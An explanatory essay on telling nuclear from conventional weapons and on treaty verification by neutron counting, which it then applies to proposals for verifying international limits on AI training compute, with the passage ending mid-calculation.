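In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba the ballistic missiles that set off the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also sent shorter-range cruise missiles for coastal defence, with about 80 nuclear warheads, and conventional cruise missiles with nearly identical airframes. American U-2 aircraft photographed the conventional cruise missiles at four sites while the nuclear ones were still in crates. Analysts identified the missiles in the photographs correctly, but wrongly concluded that the crates held conventional missiles too. The United States learned about the nuclear cruise missiles some three decades later, when former Soviet officials described the shipment after the Soviet Union collapsed.

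Acton thinks President Kennedy and his advisers probably knew about the Luna, a very short-range nuclear rocket that many accounts instead present as the weapon the Americans missed. If so, they would have expected Soviet troops might answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, but they underestimated how far those weapons could reach. A nuclear exchange involving only Lunas might have stayed on the island, while the cruise missiles could also have hit American ships at sea and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The difference would not have mattered if any nuclear use in Cuba had led to general war, which historians cannot settle.

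The Americans made the opposite mistake about some Soviet aircraft. They never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba, but assumed the ballistic missiles had nuclear warheads because they were of little use without them. Defence secretary Robert McNamara and other officials also assumed that the Il-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters had nuclear weapons. They were wrong only about the fighters. Kennedy doubted that the fighters were nuclear-armed, because he saw no reason for Moscow to start a nuclear war in such a half-hearted way.

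The reasoning about the ballistic missiles was sound for its time. Acton estimates that an early Soviet missile with a typical error of 900 metres had only about a 5% chance of hitting a building the size of the Pentagon, so a conventional warhead would usually have been wasted. As missiles became more accurate, conventional warheads became useful at longer ranges, and the reasoning no longer held.

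### The freighter of 1973

In October 1973, near the end of the Yom Kippur War between Israel and a coalition of Arab states, American sensors detected radiation that seemed to come from the *Mezhdurechensk*, a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. Analysts also found a launcher near Cairo for the Scud, a Soviet missile that could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. On 26 October the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads.

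Four days later, CIA analysts were more cautious, writing in *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (1973) that the evidence did not yet make a strong case that the weapons were there. They thought the Scud's poor accuracy still suggested a nuclear role, although a conventional Scud could also threaten cities. But the ship had no record of carrying nuclear weapons and had crossed a war zone without a naval escort. The Soviet Union could have flown warheads in faster and more safely, and it did not give even its Warsaw Pact allies access to them.

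The historian Jeffrey Richelson, whom Acton cites, reports that later tests showed this type of detector often registered radiation when none was present. Because false alarms were so common, the reading should have changed the analysts' opinion only slightly. No Soviet or Russian official has confirmed a shipment, although former officials were quick to disclose the one to Cuba. Acton concludes that a false positive "seems likely", and the evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion.

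On 5 November *Aviation Week* claimed that American satellites had photographed nuclear warheads near Scud launchers, according to JTA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt Poised to Strike Israeli Cities*. In the unredacted parts of their memo, the CIA analysts described vehicles and what was probably a missile under canvas, but they did not report seeing a warhead.

The suspicion may have had serious effects. According to Bergman's account in *The Nuclear Secrets of the Yom Kippur War*, American analysts told Israel that the Scud vehicles belonged to a nuclear unit, and Israel's chief of staff then ordered its Jericho missiles deployed. The United States had also put its nuclear forces on alert on 24 October, mainly to warn Moscow against sending troops to Egypt. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said that other intelligence had contributed, and Acton is almost certain that he meant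 the suspected warheads. But the CIA's report to Nixon came two days after the alert, so the suspicion could have contributed only if officials had already heard about it when they ordered the alert. The Soviet Union may have responded with a preliminary order to part of its rocket forces.

### China's DF-26

The DF-26 is a truck-launched missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach American bases on Guam. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's count of DF-26 launchers rose from 18 in 2018 to 300 in 2025, with 550 missiles. The DF-26 seems to have replaced the DF-21 in the nuclear role, so the differences in canisters and trucks that once helped analysts identify nuclear missiles no longer apply.

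Chinese sources have advertised that the DF-26's warhead can be changed without changing the missile. Pollack and LaFoy, in *China's DF-26*, noted that it had no public sub-designations showing which warhead it carried, unlike other Chinese missiles that come in more than one type. The Diplomat (2020) summarised their finding that the launcher seemed designed to let crews swap warheads. A photograph in a US Defense Intelligence Agency report shows a hinged door through which crews can load either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, according to The Washington Times.

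Analysts initially inferred that any DF-26 might switch quickly between conventional and nuclear roles, perhaps even after crews had loaded it onto its truck. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because a nuclear mission also needs special equipment, software and personnel. The Pentagon lists three variants of the missile, and in September 2025 China displayed one called the DF-26D, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as conventional. The door is evidence that crews could physically swap the warhead, but not of how many units have the warheads, staff and orders to do so.

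The brigade is no longer a reliable guide either. Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky* warned that China's deployment of the DF-26 could leave outsiders unable to tell its nuclear forces from its conventional ones. A brigade at Korla in western China reportedly trains for both missions. Another, the 611 Brigade, has almost finished expanding its base to a layout that Kristensen and colleagues have not seen at any other Chinese missile base. Researchers learned to interpret these bases because China built them to standard patterns, so they can infer less from a base with a new one.

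The best remaining clue is where warheads are stored and how they are moved. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China keeps nearly all its nuclear warheads apart from their launchers, in regional stores and a central facility in the Qinling mountains. Special units at each regional base store and transport them. Outside the new silo fields, crews probably attach warheads to missiles at the regional base, not at the brigade. A report described by The Washington Times (2026) found that this centralised system required frequent long journeys by road or rail, which an enemy could interrupt in a war. A convoy heading for a DF-26 unit would therefore be a valuable warning. But the risk of interruption also gives China a reason to move warheads early or store them closer to the missiles, and then there might be no convoy to see during a crisis.

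Exercises could also mislead. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that Chinese missile brigades practise being ready to launch quickly, but Kristensen and colleagues note that such drills do not require real warheads. The Pentagon's next report, published in December 2025, may omit judgements that the Pentagon still holds. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the report concentrates on new information and does not repeat older assessments.

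Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the DF-26. If China mounted each on a separate launcher, a third of the 300 DF-26 launchers would be nuclear-armed. Suppose, for illustration, that in peacetime a certain support vehicle accompanies 90% of nuclear-armed launchers and 10% of conventional ones. Seeing the vehicle would then raise the probability that a launcher was nuclear-armed from 33% to 82%. If China sent the same vehicle with 60% of its conventional launchers during a crisis, seeing it would raise the probability only to 43%, but an analyst still using the peacetime figures would put it at 82%.

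No crisis has yet shown how China would arm its DF-26 missiles. If American forces attacked DF-26s they believed were conventional, they might destroy nuclear weapons, and China might then fear more strikes on its nuclear forces.

### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Some strategists see this danger as useful. If the United States cannot tell which missiles are nuclear, it may decide not to attack any of them, which would protect China's conventional missiles. The Diplomat suggested that the risk might be part of the DF-26's appeal to Chinese leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling called the general idea a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deters an opponent by making a conflict harder for either side to control.

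Chinese experts generally deny that their government mixed its nuclear and conventional forces for this purpose. Two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, agree that it did not set out to do so, but argue that it has since discovered the benefits and become reluctant to separate the forces. China's long practice of keeping separate brigades supports the view that the ambiguity was not planned. That practice is weaker evidence about the DF-26, a later missile that China built to take either kind of warhead.

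Russian officials and experts have tended to worry more about American weapons. Some, including the senior official Anatoly Antonov, feared that future American boost-glide weapons would be able to carry nuclear warheads, although the United States said they would be purely conventional. This accurately described American plans, but Russia had no good way to check it.

In reply to the deterrence argument, Acton says that ambiguity can frighten an opponent at the wrong moment. For example, China might send nuclear and conventional missiles out of their bases together to make them harder to tell apart. China might only want to protect the conventional missiles, but Washington could conclude that it was preparing a nuclear attack. Ambiguity also deters only an opponent who is in doubt. American planners misidentified the cruise missiles in Cuba and had no doubt about them, so the missiles' nuclear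 warheads did nothing to discourage an invasion.

Deliberate ambiguity may well deter some attacks, but it makes the attacks that still happen more dangerous. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to answer a conventional attack on their nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, which gives an attacker good reason to hesitate. They also suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing part of it and therefore less likely to overreact.

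### Which remedies an outsider could check

Basing nuclear and conventional missiles separately would be the easiest remedy to monitor in peacetime, because satellites can locate brigades and compare their equipment. But satellites could not confirm that a conventional base had no nuclear warheads in its bunkers, and separate basing would help little once missiles from different bases mixed in the field. A state may also resist it for fear of showing an enemy exactly where its nuclear missiles are.

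Acton proposes that China, Russia and the United States declare each type of missile and aircraft as nuclear, conventional or dual-use. Other states could prove that a "conventional" declaration was false by detecting a nuclear warhead for that type, but failing to find one would prove little. Observers could not tell from a truthful "dual-use" declaration whether a particular missile or aircraft was carrying a nuclear weapon. Declarations would help most with single-role types, because observers who trusted them would not have to guess how each missile or aircraft was armed.

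He also suggests that the three states privately describe any visible differences between their nuclear and conventional units, such as different support vehicles. Satellite images could show whether units followed the description in peacetime. But in a crisis, the owner could send the wrong vehicles on purpose, and a state that feared an attack on its nuclear forces would have little reason to reveal the differences.

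Verbal assurances are the hardest to check. Acton recommends that the United States announce, when it is true, that none of its aircraft are carrying nuclear weapons. A government preparing a surprise attack would say the same, so the statement would be believed only if the listener already had some reason to trust it. Acton also proposes that intelligence analysts tell leaders how confident they are before any strike on ambiguous weapons, which outsiders would not need to verify. This would not make the weapons easier to identify, but it might keep a guess from becoming a firm assumption by the time it reaches leaders.

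An owner can sometimes resolve doubts about whether a weapon has a nuclear role by showing it. In 1978, American surveillance flights could not establish whether new Soviet MiG-23s in Cuba were a conventional export version or one with a nuclear role, because the differences were too small to see from the air. The United States protested that November. The following February, the magazine of Cuba's armed forces printed high-quality photographs, and the CIA concluded that the aircraft were clearly the conventional version. The photographs worked because the two versions had different parts. But two DF-26 missiles with different warheads could look the same even up close, so inspectors would have to open them or measure their radiation.

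## Neutron measurements of missiles and containers

Inspectors can look for a warhead inside a closed missile or container by counting the neutrons that come out. Plutonium emits neutrons constantly, and they pass easily through a missile's skin or a canister wall. A high neutron count comes from the warhead itself, whereas bunkers and convoys only suggest that a missile is nuclear-armed, and the sealed cables of a converted bomber are evidence only of what it could carry. However, inspectors have to get within tens of metres, which usually requires the owner's consent, and they may miss a weapon that contains uranium instead of plutonium.

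### How many neutrons a warhead emits

Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, but about 6% of it is plutonium-240, which forms alongside it in a reactor. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, releasing neutrons. The joint American and Soviet study *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) puts the rate at about 910 neutrons per second per gram of plutonium-240.

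Their model warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium, and therefore 240 grams of plutonium-240, which emits about 220,000 neutrons per second. If nothing absorbs them, they spread evenly over a sphere, so the number crossing each unit of area at a distance r is

flux = neutrons per second / 4πr²

A sphere with a radius of one metre around the plutonium has an area of about 126,000 square centimetres, so the flux at that distance is 1.7 neutrons per square centimetre per second. That is about 350 times the natural background from cosmic rays, which is about 0.005 at sea level.

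A real warhead would emit more, because some of these neutrons split other nuclei and release further neutrons. Fetter and colleagues simulated this and obtained about 400,000 neutrons per second at the warhead's surface. By the same formula, the flux from such a warhead would fall to the background level 25 metres away.

Inspectors can detect a weaker signal by counting for longer, since the signal grows in proportion to time while random variation in the background grows only with the square root of time. But the gain in range is small. Doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter, so the count must last 16 times as long. Fetter and colleagues estimated a maximum range of 15 to 40 metres for a one-minute count, depending on the detector, and 40 to 110 metres for an hour. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that the Soviet geochemist Valeri Barsukov had claimed that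 detectors could find warheads kilometres away. At one kilometre, the neutron flux from a warhead would be less than a thousandth of the background, even if the air absorbed no neutrons.

Highly enriched uranium is much harder to detect than plutonium. A kilogram of it emits fewer than two neutrons per second, compared with about 56,000 for a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium.

### The SS-25 canister test

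The INF Treaty provided for a neutron check on SS-25 canisters to catch a hidden SS-20. This was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

In the summer of 1989, an American team visited two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and measured the neutrons coming from the missile canisters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and inspectors used them as the benchmark for later inspections. In December, the two governments signed a memorandum on how to take the measurements. Inspectors could measure only from outside a canister, the hosts could watch throughout, and both sides recorded the data.

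If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the parties treated the missile as permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviet Union had to open the canister for the inspectors to see inside. Three similar warheads would emit about three times as many neutrons as one, so a normally armed SS-20 would have been far outside the margin. An SS-20 with no warheads would also have failed, because its reading would have been much too low.

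A cheater could still have exploited the margin. Several centimetres of polyethylene, a hydrogen-rich plastic, could stop half of the neutrons, which would have reduced the signal from three warheads to that of one and a half. An SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed without any shield. Inspectors could guard against both tricks by having one canister opened at random, whatever the readings. If one of nine canisters at a base had held an SS-20, they would have had an 11% chance of finding it on each visit. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year in its first three years, across all types of site, and the United States used all of them. A state might well have hidden one missile without being caught, but it would have run a serious risk if it hid many.

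### Imaging at Votkinsk

Missiles left the Votkinsk plant without their warheads, so neutron counting could not help the American inspectors stationed at its gate identify them. The United States therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to image a missile canister on a railway wagon. Its images could show whether the rocket stages inside had the dimensions of an SS-25 or an SS-20.

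In March 1990 the Soviet Union moved several missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors image them. The machine was ready, but the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would operate it. The United States protested that moving the missiles breached the treaty, and imaging began after the two sides settled the procedures. The United States was reasonably concerned that it could not determine what a canister had held once it left, and the Soviet Union that an X-ray image could reveal a lot of design information irrelevant to whether a missile was banned. A neutron detector produces only a number, which is one reason the canister test in the field caused less trouble.

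### Confirming that an object is not nuclear

Under START I and New START, inspectors used neutron detectors to check objects that the host declared to be non-nuclear. They might find such objects under covers on a missile's front section when they counted its warheads, and the host had to let them check. START I also allowed neutron measurements of long-range air-launched cruise missiles that the owner said were conventional.

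The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 34*, which the parties to START I signed in 1995, sets out the procedure in detail. The American detector was a block of polyethylene containing tubes of helium-3 gas. The plastic slows the neutrons, the gas captures them, and each capture produces an electrical pulse, which a counter adds up for 150 seconds. Some Russian detectors needed 1,000 seconds, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. The test had four steps:

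1. The host's escort took two background counts at least ten metres from the object and averaged them. If the average was above 450, the escort had to find a quieter spot.
2. The inspectors and the escort worked out a comparison number by adding four times the square root of the background to the background itself, and rounding up.
3. The inspectors chose a point on the object and a distance between 7 centimetres and 2 metres. The escort took two counts there and averaged them.
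4. If this average was no higher than the comparison number, the parties accepted that the object was non-nuclear. If it was higher, they recorded the fact in the inspection report.

For example, the square root of a background of 315 counts is 17.75. Four times that is 71, so the comparison number is 315 + 71 = 386. When the background and the reading at the object are each averaged over two counts, this number is four standard deviations above the background. Random variation would put a harmless object above it about once in 30,000 tests, if the background at the object was the same as ten metres away.

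The detection rate depends on what is in the weapon. The table applies the START rule to the four model warheads of Fetter and colleagues. It assumes the 100-kilogram transportable detector they describe, which would record about 315 background counts in 150 seconds. The tamper is a layer of heavy metal around the core.

| Core | Tamper | Neutrons per second at the surface | Counts above background at 2 metres | Over the limit of 71? |
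|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg plutonium | Tungsten or depleted uranium | 400,000 | About 50,000 | Yes |
| 12 kg enriched uranium | Depleted uranium | 1,400 | About 180 | Yes |
| 12 kg enriched uranium | Tungsten | 30 | About 4 | No |

To hide the plutonium warhead, an evader would have to cut its signal by a factor of about 700. That would take roughly half a metre of polyethylene on every side, and a Tomahawk cruise missile is only about half a metre wide. Shielding is a more serious problem with large containers, so START I let inspectors test cruise missile containers for it. The escort put a small neutron source inside the container, and the inspectors measured it there and again outside at the same distance. If the container blocked more than half of the neutrons, the inspectors recorded this in their report. A container that passed could still halve the signal from a plutonium warhead,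 from 50,000 counts to 25,000, but the lower count would be just as conclusive.

The main gap in detection is the warhead model in the bottom row of the table. Fetter and colleagues designed it as a worst case and doubted that either country had such a warhead, but they accepted that a country could build one. An evader could also purify the plutonium. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated in *Fissile Materials and Weapon Design* that this would require cutting the proportion of plutonium-240 by a factor of 400 to 4,000, at a cost of perhaps $5 million per warhead. They thought a cheater might find this tolerable, since a warhead and its share of a missile cost about as much. But this method could not hide existing warheads, because the state would have to build new ones.

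Inspectors could look for uranium by firing neutrons at an object and detecting the extra neutrons released when its nuclei split. Fetter and colleagues estimated that this would reveal any unshielded warhead at about ten metres, though it might endanger people nearby and expose design secrets. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes the same technique while discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a nuclear warhead.

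Each party also had to trust the equipment. The host might suspect that a detector was secretly recording more than a neutron count, and the inspectors might suspect that the host had tampered with it. Under the 1995 agreement, the host could spend 30 days examining a sample of each piece of equipment before approving it. Inspectors then stored their detectors at the point of entry, in tamper-proof containers that their own country supplied. Before each use, they held a neutron source of known strength against the detector to check that the detector's sensitivity was within 15% of the laboratory value.

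New START kept the neutron measurement for objects that the host declared non-nuclear. Sandia National Laboratories designed the original American equipment for the INF Treaty in the late 1980s, and as it aged, technicians were calling retired suppliers for spare parts. Sandia built a lighter replacement, which Russia examined for 30 days before inspectors took it to Russian bases. The device only counts neutrons and its approval was slow, but the approval let both sides use it for years without renegotiating it.

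### Sea-launched cruise missiles

In the late 1980s the hardest case was the sea-launched cruise missile. The US Navy had nuclear and conventional versions of the Tomahawk, and many ships and submarines could carry either. The Soviet Union wanted limits on the nuclear versions. *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers, 1989), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, lists three reasons senior officers gave for calling such limits unverifiable. They said the missiles were too small for anyone to estimate confidently how many the Soviet Union had, nobody could tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones, and crews might secretly convert one into the other.

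Inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell nuclear-armed cruise missiles from conventional ones, because a cruise missile has little room to shield a plutonium warhead and inspectors on a pier could get within two metres of it. They could then seal each missile that passed, so that a later conversion would break the seal. Neither step would reveal missiles that the owner had never declared. Myers reviewed several other measures, including identifying tags and monitoring at factory gates, and concluded that there were no technical barriers to verification. He advised the Navy to argue that the missiles were militarily useful and to stop arguing that limits were unverifiable. His conclusion is sound for declared missiles but too confident about undeclared ones, because factory monitoring works only at factories that the inspectors know about.

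### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested several detectors on a real warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences organised the experiment. The Soviet Navy had emptied all but one of the ship's 16 launch tubes, leaving a nuclear-armed cruise missile near the bow. According to Cochran, who led the American team, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, overruled a senior weapon designer who had objected strenuously to lending a warhead. Valerie Thomas, a Princeton researcher who observed the experiment, published an analysis that year of how to verify limits on these missiles.

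Two Soviet helicopters flew past the ship with large neutron detectors. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and looked for any where the count exceeded the expected background by more than three standard deviations. From about 30 metres, the zone with the missile measured 6.9 counts per second above background, well above the threshold of 2.5. One other zone was borderline.

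From about 76 metres, the excess in the missile's zone was 2.9 counts per second, just above the threshold of 2.7. The nine zones without a warhead should have averaged no excess, but they averaged 0.9 counts per second above background, perhaps because cosmic rays knock neutrons out of a ship's steel. Subtracting 0.9 from the missile's zone would leave 2.0, which is below the threshold, while the same correction to the closer flight would still leave a clear detection. The experiment therefore supports a range of about 30 metres better than the 100 to 150 metres that the system's designers claimed.

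The conditions also made detection easy, because the launcher was above deck with no shielding, everyone knew where the missile was, and nobody was trying to hide it. Belyaev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered concealment. They also reported that the system had detected nuclear weapons on several American warships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*. Outsiders cannot check this, because the US Navy does not confirm which ships carry nuclear weapons.

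Two Soviet gamma-ray detectors failed to detect the warhead. One was on a vessel alongside the cruiser and could not distinguish the warhead's gamma rays from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel. The other was on shore, too far away to detect them.

The scientists agreed that the experiment showed several kinds of detector could find an unshielded warhead, but that finding one behind shielding or near a ship's reactor would be extremely hard. The US government remained unconvinced. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected a proposal to move tactical nuclear weapons from ships to storage on land, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. He also warned that loading them back onto ships in a crisis might alarm observers. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that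 their navies would take these weapons off surface ships. They did so without a treaty or inspections, so the obstacle had been more political than technical. Congress has since directed the Navy to develop a new nuclear-armed cruise missile, so telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional Tomahawks could become relevant again.

### Why identifying a warhead reveals more

The American team on the *Slava* used a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray. Each radioactive isotope's gamma rays have their own set of energies, so inspectors can use the spectrum to identify the materials in a warhead. The hosts allowed ten minutes of measurement, but the team stretched this to about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods.

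Cochran and his colleagues thought that a spectrum from such a short measurement would not reveal sensitive design information. Russian weapon laboratories disagreed, and work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California supported them. Scientists there started from a library of American designs and adjusted them until the calculated spectrum matched the measured one. Cochran was told that they had identified a two-stage weapon that drew much of its energy from enriched uranium. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, but a warhead's owner is unlikely to let inspectors decide which design details are safe to reveal.

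A test for absence avoids most of this problem. Inspectors only need to compare a neutron count with the background, without knowing what a real warhead looks like, and measuring an object that contains no plutonium reveals no warhead secrets. Confirming that an object is a warhead is harder, because a count above background might also come from a piece of plutonium or a commercial neutron source. Inspectors have to look for features that a fake would lack, which are often the ones the owner wants to hide.

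Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that takes a detailed measurement but shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. One type checks for attributes, such as whether the object contains weapon-grade plutonium. Another compares the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) names two well-known American systems, TRADS for attributes and TRIS for templates. Both rely on gamma rays that the object emits on its own. Systems of this kind struggle with highly enriched uranium because its gamma rays have low energies and the uranium absorbs most of them.

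The barrier also has to satisfy both the owner, who worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors, who worry that it will show a green light for a fake warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns of both failures and favours templates. It suggests taking the template from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence has to put real warheads on them. Confidential checks on AI workloads would face the same conflict between owners and inspectors.

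A newer design tries to make the barrier simple enough for both sides to examine. It sends a beam of neutrons through the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so the gaps in the transmitted beam show which isotopes are present, including those of uranium. Earlier versions recorded the whole spectrum. For *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a circuit that counts only the neutrons in a few chosen energy windows and collects no data on the rest. It uses separate analogue components, which leave less room for hidden functions than a computer does. The circuit is a proof of concept, and a treaty partner would still have to be convinced that nobody had changed the windows.

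### A field test at Menzingen

On 8 March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged a mock inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* lists the Swiss Army and Princeton University among its partners. A visiting team had to confirm that the site held no nuclear weapons, following a model protocol UNIDIR had written for the purpose.

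*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes how the inspectors measured selected containers with both neutron and gamma-ray detectors. Gamma rays can reveal some uranium weapons that a neutron count would miss. To protect the host's secrets, the detectors gave as little output as possible, displaying no spectra and storing no data, according to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023).

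The exercise was a useful trial of the procedures, but it could not measure a detection rate, because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and none of the containers held one. The false-alarm rate could also differ at a working base, which would have more varied equipment and perhaps other sources of radiation.

*Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons* (Podvig, 2023) explains how such inspections could support an agreement to keep warheads in central stores, away from missiles and aircraft. Inspectors could visit the bunkers at the bases and check that they held no nuclear weapons, which would address the doubt about places such as the Kaliningrad storage site. Each visit would show only that the bunkers were empty that day, so inspectors would also need seals, repeat visits or monitoring of the roads to know whether warheads had arrived since.

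## What a limit on AI training would count

An AI model is a file of numbers, so it emits nothing like the neutrons that let inspectors detect a plutonium warhead. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fit on a single two-terabyte drive. Its owner can copy it within hours and keep the copies anywhere. But training a leading model in a reasonable time takes thousands of AI chips, so many proposals for international limits target training compute.

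The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking compute. Developers need it to build the most capable models, large amounts are hard to hide, and states can withhold it, unlike data or algorithms. Inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies have much of it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

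Some of these advantages may not last. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and other manufacturers may catch up with TSMC. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. A government could prove that a model took less than the permitted compute to train, and the model could still be dangerous.

### Reporting thresholds, caps and bans

The mildest rule is a duty to report. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold pose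 systemic risk, and their developers must notify the European Commission.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international version. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that owns the chips would check the notification before granting access. This would work best when the developer rents its chips, because a developer with its own data centre would be checking its own notification.

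A cap would forbid any training run that used more than an agreed amount of compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap of this kind in 2023. The parties would have to decide what counts as one run, since a developer could stop just below the cap and later continue training the same model under a new name. A California law in force since January 2026 addresses this by counting compute used for later fine-tuning toward its own threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

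A stricter treaty could ban training and permit only inference. In practice, the ban would be a very low cap on training compute, because it would have to exempt small runs such as fine-tuning a small model, which anyone can do on a single computer in a few hours.

| Rule | What a verifier has to establish | Must the verifier tell training from inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters | How many chips each site has, and how fast they are | No |
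| Report large training runs | That nobody completed a large run without reporting it | Yes |
| Cap on training compute | That no run exceeded the cap | Yes, unless the available chips could not reach it |
| Ban on training, with inference permitted | That the chips ran only inference | Yes |

Negotiators could avoid having to distinguish training from other uses by adapting SALT II's rule for counting warheads and treating every data centre as if it spent all its time on training. A verifier would then only need to know how many chips there were. But companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so the rule would overcount their training far more than SALT II overcounted the Minuteman III's warheads. This would give companies a strong reason to oppose it.

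### Checking what operators declare, and what they don't

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how states could check such rules. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been through formal peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it assumes that a state may be determined to hide violations. The verifier has three jobs:

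- **Check the declared uses.** An operator declares a workload, and the verifier checks that the models and outputs really came from it. The verifier also checks that the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- **Account for all use at known sites.** A truthful declaration about 60% of a site's chips says nothing about the other 40%.
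- **Look for hidden sites.** These include secret data centres and large collections of chips spread over many places.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for these jobs:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The verifier may not trust the chips' supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
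| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared workload | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate a site's total compute, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared workload | Needs new sensors and secure computers for the reruns |
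| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Fails if the few people who know stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Fails if employees lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. The layers that rely on employees are less independent than they claim. If a state confines a secret training run to a small, loyal team, whistleblower programmes and interviews could fail together. The technical layers are more independent of one another, but taps and sensors on known chips reveal nothing about chips the verifier hasn't found. Baker and colleagues therefore include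 separate mechanisms for finding hidden sites.

The layers also differ in how soon they could work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on problems such as building tamper-proof enclosures. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think verification hardware that rival states could rely on would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

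Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical access could often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. States could start immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. The count would show how much training a site could do, but not whether it was doing any.

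### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to the six layers because they are less robust. They still help in estimating a site's size, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove.

Suppose an analyst counts 80 cooling units on a roof and knows that each can remove 1.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, for a total of 120 MW. If the operator keeps a sixth of the units as spares, the site can run at about 100 MW. If the site removes all its heat by evaporating water, it will use roughly 3,600 tonnes a day. That use may show up in water permits, and the vapor may form a visible plume in cold weather. Thermal images can show whether the cooling equipment is running.

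The capacity of the grid connection gives a separate estimate, because it limits how much power the site can draw unless the operator also generates power there. Builders often publish such figures. Crusoe, an American developer, said in 2025 that the campus it was building in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's use would have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. A state hiding a site would publish nothing, and it could put the building underground or next to a factory that also used a lot of power.

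An analyst can turn the power capacity into an upper estimate of training compute. Assume that a 100 MW site uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that during training. These values roughly fit Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

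number of chips = 100,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000

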